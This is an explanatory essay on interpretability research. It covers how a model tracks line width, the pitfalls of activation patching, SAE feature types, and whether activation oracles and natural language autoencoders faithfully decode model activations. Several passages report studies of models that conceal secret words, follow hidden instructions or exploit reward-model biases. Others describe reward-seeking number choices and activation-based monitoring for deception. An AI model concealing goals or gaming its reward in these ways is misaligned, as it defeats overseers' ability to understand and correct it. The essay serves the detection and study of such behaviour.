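Unlike a straight line, a curve can keep neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish without making the activations for high counts enormous. It also lets certain attention heads compare two counts by rotation. An attention head turns the current token's vector into a query and each earlier token's vector into a key, then draws the most information from tokens whose keys point in the same direction as the query. At the end of each earlier line, the model stores that line's width on a similar curve.

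A simplified version uses a circle with 2° for each character. A width of 50 is then at 100°. Let the head add 10° to the angle of the current count, so that the match between the two is

cos(width angle − count angle − 10°).

When the line width is 50, the match is cos 50° = 0.64 at 20 characters, 0.99 at 42 and 1 at 45. When the width is 100, the match peaks at 95. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored both counts as plain numbers along a line, the comparison would multiply them, and the product would keep growing as characters were added.

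The output of one such head is ambiguous, as a single cricket neuron's is. One head's output was similar with 5 characters remaining and with 17. Other heads in the same layer rotate the curve by different amounts, and the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes all the values the model needs. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

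The researchers tested this account by changing the activations. Removing the six-dimensional space that contains the character count made the model's predictions much worse where a line should end and had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" example, they also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count c:

new activation = old activation − average for 42 + average for c.

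Making this change only within the six dimensions changed whether the model ended the line. Because the rest of the activation stayed the same, this is good evidence that the later layers read the curve itself and not just something correlated with it.

The mechanism also explains an unusual mistake. In files that list changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where the count may need to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into ordinary prose, some heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attended to the "@@", and the model became much less likely to end the line in the right place. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly symbols used in code.

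Gurnee and colleagues had started with probes and made little progress. They were looking for mixtures of the current position and the line width, although the model represents the two separately, and they expected each quantity to lie along a straight line. As with the Othello board, the probes worked much better once they had found the right variables.

### Can an intervention be misleading?

Replacing one activation with another is a form of activation patching. In the usual version, a researcher runs a network on two inputs, copies some of the activations from one run into the other and observes how the output changes. Hu and colleagues warn that the result can depend on how the researcher chose the second input and measured the effect.

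Causal abstraction uses patching to test a whole hypothesis about how a network computes something. The hypothesis is an algorithm with named variables, and the researcher matches each variable to part of the network. For example, a model might calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 by first finding the sum S = 21. To test this, the researcher runs the model on (3 + 5) × 4 + 1 and copies the part that supposedly holds S, now 8, into the first calculation. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 8 × 2 + 7 = 23, which is not the answer to either original problem. The share of such swaps with the predicted result is the interchange-intervention accuracy. (When Claude Opus 4.5 did the first calculation, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successive layers.)

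A variable may be spread across many units, so researchers often search for a direction to patch rather than a unit. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that such a patch can work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Consider a network that receives a number x and has three hidden units,

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x,

with the output 2h₂ + h₃. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. Nothing reads the first unit, and the second is dormant for every input.

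The activations are (5, 0, 5) in a run with x = 5 and (1, 0, 1) in a run with x = 1. Patching the direction (1, 1, 0) from the first run into the second changes the second run's activations to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred x. But the patch used information from the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally zero. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output. The result could therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that the network represents x along (1, 1, 0).

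Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion in this argument is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They argued that Makelov and colleagues had found illusions in real language models because of how they trained and evaluated their patches. This may be right about those cases, but the three-unit example doesn't depend on how patches are trained or evaluated. In that example, no input produces an activation of 2 in the second unit, so the researcher could discover the problem by comparing patched activations with those that occur naturally.

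A more general difficulty is that if the mapping between the algorithm and the network can be any function, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In one experiment, they tested language models with random weights on identifying the recipient in sentences such as "Anna and Tom were cooking, and Tom passed the salt to". The models could not do the task, yet the interchange-intervention accuracy was 100%.

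This is possible because, if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough mapping can identify the input from the activation and calculate S itself. When the test requires S to be 8, the mapping can select an activation that leads the later layers to the right answer. The network's output then matches the prediction, even though the network never calculated a sum.

In causal abstraction, the most accurate mapping may show nothing about the network. Powerful probes raised the same problem, but it is more surprising here because interventions were supposed to solve it. Tiago Pimentel, who had recommended using the most accurate probe to measure information, also worked on the new result.

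Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings. This rules out the trick but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is part of what they want to find out. A better restriction would come from the parts of the network that read the activations. In the counting study, the weights of the attention heads determine how the model compares the two curves, so the researchers could not invent the comparison. The Jacobian lens likewise uses derivatives of the model's own later layers, although averaging them discards any reading that depends on context.

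### Features for the input and features for the output

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a common form of dictionary learning that gives each feature two vectors. The encoder vector works like a probe and determines when the feature is active, while the decoder vector is what the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The two vectors can point in different directions, as the vectors for reading and storing "cat" did in the earlier example.

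Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it. If it is active in texts about cooking, they call it a cooking feature, and they might expect that adding its decoder vector to the activations would make a model write about cooking. This method, called steering, often fails. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish input features, which mainly reflect patterns in the text the model receives, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it produces. They gave each feature an input score and an output score, and found that few features scored highly on both. Steering worked two to three times as well after they excluded features with low output scores.

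The counting study contains a clear example of each kind. Some features become active as the end of a line approaches, however long the next word is. Others become active only when the next word won't fit, and these directly raise the probability of a line break. Both kinds are active near the ends of lines, so a researcher who looked only at when they were active could easily confuse them. Gurnee and colleagues at first found dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and could tell them apart only by testing them on specially constructed text.

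A network can use a feature that has a low output score. The features for the character count don't favour any particular word, but attention heads read them and the line break depends on the result. Similarly, neurons in the visual cortex can be essential for a movement without driving a muscle. To find out whether anything reads such a feature, a researcher has to look for effects on later activations as well as on the output.

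### When does an activation represent something?

Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for when part of a language model represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The first two criteria correspond to the conceptions of representation as information and as used information. Harding also explained how to test the criteria with probes.

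The character count easily meets the first two criteria, since researchers can decode it and replacing it changes where the line ends. It also seems to meet the third, because when a line has 42 characters and researchers substitute the average activation for a count of 20, the later layers respond as if the line were shorter than it is.

The mistakes caused by "@@" are harder to classify. The model might be misrepresenting the number of characters since the last line break, or its activations might represent the number since the last mark that restarts the count, which "@@" does in code. In the second case, the count could be correct, and the error would lie in using it to format prose. This is the same problem as the frog and the pellet. Harding's criteria require that error be possible, but meeting them does not determine which of the two contents is right.

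Hu and colleagues focus more on explaining how a network works than on defining representation. They offer five principles and warn that every conclusion depends on the method of measurement. First, researchers should treat their choice of what to study, such as single units, features or whole populations, as a hypothesis. Someone who looked at only one of the character count's ten features could easily misunderstand it, because the attention heads rotate the curve rather than any single feature. Second, researchers should distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.

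The third principle is to distinguish a part's causal relevance from its causal role. Disabling an attention head may change the output, but that doesn't show what the head computes, and other components may partly compensate for the loss. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, while permanent damage to it causes only a passing deficit. The silencing also disturbs other circuits, so researchers can't treat its effect as a measure of what the region does. To identify a role, they need to predict a specific pattern of effects. The account of the boundary-detecting heads does this by predicting how many characters will remain when each head responds most strongly.

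The fourth principle concerns how the parts depend on one another. In one experiment on mice, researchers briefly silenced a motor area that prepares movements. When they silenced it in one hemisphere, its preparatory activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Each hemisphere can apparently restore the other's activity, which no experiment on a single hemisphere would have revealed.

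Researchers should look for what stays the same across conditions and use it to reconsider what they chose to study. In some language models, the algorithm stays much the same during training even as the components that carry it out change. Gurnee and colleagues found similar features for the character count with dictionaries of different sizes, so these features are probably not an accident of one dictionary. It is less certain that other models count in the same way. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the study on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and disputes part of Anthropic's account.

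## Can a second language model decode the first one's activations?

A probe recovers one variable, which the researcher has to choose in advance. Since 2024, researchers have also used a second language model as the decoder. They insert activations from the first model, the target, into the second, which describes in words what the activations contain. The main difficulty is telling how much of the description comes from the activations.

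### From patching to training

*Patchscopes* (2024) introduced a general form of the method. A researcher runs the target on a text and saves the activation at one token. The researcher then runs the translator, often a copy of the target, on a separate prompt such as "The name of the city is" and replaces one of the translator's activations with the saved one. The translator's remaining layers process the inserted activation, and the text it then generates is the decoded answer. The logit lens is a special case in which the activation goes straight to the last layer of the same model.

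This approach requires no training, but the translator may handle an unfamiliar vector badly. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues also introduced in 2024, trains the translator. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that researchers prompt the target to take on a known attribute, such as a persona, and have another language model write questions and answers about that attribute. The translator learns to give those answers from the target's activations.

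Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained translators on more varied tasks. The oracle's prompt contains a question and one placeholder for each saved vector v. After an early layer, the researchers rescale v to the length of the placeholder's own activation h and add the two:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|.

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the saved vector v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). The result would be the same if v were (0, 2), so the oracle receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length.

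The training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about the target's instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In more than half, the task was to produce up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations the oracle received.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models whose outputs concealed information. Twenty versions of Gemma 2 9B gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined activations. When Llama 3.3 70B followed a hidden instruction, the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

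*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for questions with known answers. Its translator writes a short description of an activation h, and another model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into an activation ĥ. The pair is trained to make |h − ĥ|² small. For three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

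This objective does not require the description to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries of the preceding text, which kept the later descriptions in ordinary English. The translator also receives no question, so it cannot infer the expected answer from one. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. The researchers later found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

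### Where does the answer come from?

A powerful probe can learn a task itself, and a language model already stores many facts before it is trained to decode activations. Suppose the target processes a text about the Eiffel Tower and the translator outputs "France". The target may have retrieved the country, or the translator may have recovered only the words "Eiffel Tower" from the activations and supplied the country from its own stored facts.

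Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tried to separate these possibilities. They first gave the same language model the original text without any activations. On six kinds of question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% with only the text. A translator trained on LatentQA also averaged 64%, and the Patchscopes method averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, the model given only the text averaged 68%, and the trained translator averaged 61%.

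They also trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and asked an ordinary Llama the same questions about the reconstruction. The Llama scored 82% on currencies and 76% on sports, compared with 79% and 84% for the translator. These benchmarks therefore can't show whether a translator has found anything beyond the input text.

Their experiment with invented people is more damaging. They fine-tuned the target on biographies that the translator had never seen, then gave the target new prompts about those people. The translator named the right country of origin 72% of the time when the country fitted the person's name. This fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the people, and to 0% when the names and facts were both fictional. In the shuffled case, the translator's answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled facts the target had learned, so it was mostly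 relying on its own associations.

Li and colleagues also taught the fictional facts to the translator instead of the target. The translator gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, although the target could not have known it. Guessing would succeed at least 10% of the time, since each question had no more than ten possible answers, but even a lucky guess used fictional words that only the translator had learned.

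Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. Their oracles scored about 14% on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained translator. Often only three to five of the 100 invented people shared an answer, so giving that answer every time would score 3–5%. The oracles had never seen these people, so the improvement probably came from the activations. Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but training made no clear difference for that model.

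They also questioned whether the activations contained the facts in an accessible form. The fine-tuned targets answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of them. A translator's failure may therefore result from what the target has learned as well as from the translator's own tendencies. Li and colleagues' result still shows that a correct description need not come from the activation.

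### What would make a description faithful?

There would be stronger evidence that the second model is decoding the activations if its description reported facts absent from the text, changed when the activation changed but the text did not, or predicted what the target model does after an intervention. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) similarly evaluates models' explanations of their own behaviour by whether they help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

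| Method | Reports facts absent from the text | Changes with the activation | Predicts the effect of an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes and LatentQA | No clear success with invented people | Often follows the translator's associations instead | Not shown |
| Activation oracles | Sometimes | For steering, but rarely for differences in reasoning | Not shown |
| Natural language autoencoders | Probably | For broad themes | Sometimes for changed activations, but not for changed prompts |

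The secret words are good evidence that oracles can report facts absent from the text, although the oracle was wrong about four times in five. The oracle also doesn't indicate when its answers can be trusted. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) found that agreement among twenty sampled answers was the best-calibrated measure of confidence for free-text answers.

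The evidence for autoencoders is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases in the model that scored its answers. It learned about these biases from documents about a fictional Oxford study. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study even when the prompt did not mention it. But the researchers had started the translator as a copy of the same fine-tuned model, so the name might have come from the translator's own training. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring model, which suggests that they also depended on the activations.

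In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested a weaker form of hidden knowledge. Qwen3-8B usually identified a writer's native language or a book's period better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text did contain the information. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen had but could not readily report.

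A researcher can test whether an oracle responds to the activation by keeping the tokens the same and changing what came before them. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, researchers gave Qwen 3 32B problems with or without a necessary fact and found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in its reasoning in both conditions. For 53 of these phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict in both conditions on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. A probe would help show whether the activations for those phrases contained the difference.

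The oracle did better when the researchers pushed the target's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate. It detected the change while the target's text still looked almost normal. Autoencoders' descriptions also mentioned testing more often when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed Opus 4.6 towards the idea that it was being tested, and less often when they pushed it away from that idea. This happened even on tasks where the model's own text never mentioned testing.

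Accurate reconstruction is good evidence that a description has the right theme, but not that each sentence in it is true. In one case, the descriptions correctly identified the text as being about Korean historical records but named a source it did not mention. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found that the reconstruction could depend on as little as about 2% of a description's specific claims, so much of the rest could be false without greatly affecting the score.

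*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. The reconstructor is built from the target's early layers, so a translator could help it just by quoting the text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, and it captured 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% for an autoencoder that read activations from 12 positions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

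Researchers can test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's output changes accordingly. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a description of its activation mentioned "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", along with related words, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation, which changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. However, adding a "mouse" direction might produce "mouse" even if the model had never planned to write "rabbit".

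Another edit avoids most of this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The description had probably captured something that affected the choice, since the edit did not simply insert the answer.

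Predicting the effects of changes to the prompt has been less successful. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that agents with tools for reading activations did no better at this than agents that only read the transcript. For example, an agent might have to predict whether renaming a function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" would change how often the model misstated the function's range. The researchers counted a claim that an edit would change the behaviour as true if the behaviour's frequency changed by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed by no more than 15.

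Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would do with a different prompt. This is plausible, since an activation comes from one run and editing the prompt creates another. A description of the activation could then be accurate without helping to predict the result of the edit.

### Is the translator a reader?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the translator a "reader" and the reconstructor a "writer". The translator does respond to the activations. But in theories that require a reader for representation, the reader is usually a part of the system that uses the activity to do something, and the target normally works without the translator. A researcher could retrain an oracle to answer "yes" wherever it now answers "no" without changing anything in the target. It would be strange if the retraining reversed what the target's activations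 represented.

The best reply is that the translator begins as a copy of the target, so it may read the activations much as the target's own later layers do. This is most persuasive for Patchscopes, which can leave the copied layers unchanged. It is less persuasive for the autoencoder, whose translator produced nonsense without preliminary training because it had never received a late-layer activation as an input token. Some of its ability to read activations therefore came from training that the target did not receive.

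The translator more plausibly counts as a reader if somebody acts on its output. Suppose a company stops a model whenever the translator's description of an activation indicates deception. The model, the translator and the stopping mechanism then form a larger system in which the activation has a use, like an infant's internal state that makes it cry and brings a parent. For this larger system, the activation might represent a need to stop the model, but for the model alone it might represent something else or nothing.

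Dingeto's method trains simple linear decoders alongside the target model, so that the target's activations keep chosen information readable. What the decoders can extract therefore partly shapes the activations. On a theory such as Millikan's, where a signal's history of successful use determines its content, this gives the decoders a much stronger claim to be readers than a translator that researchers attach after training.
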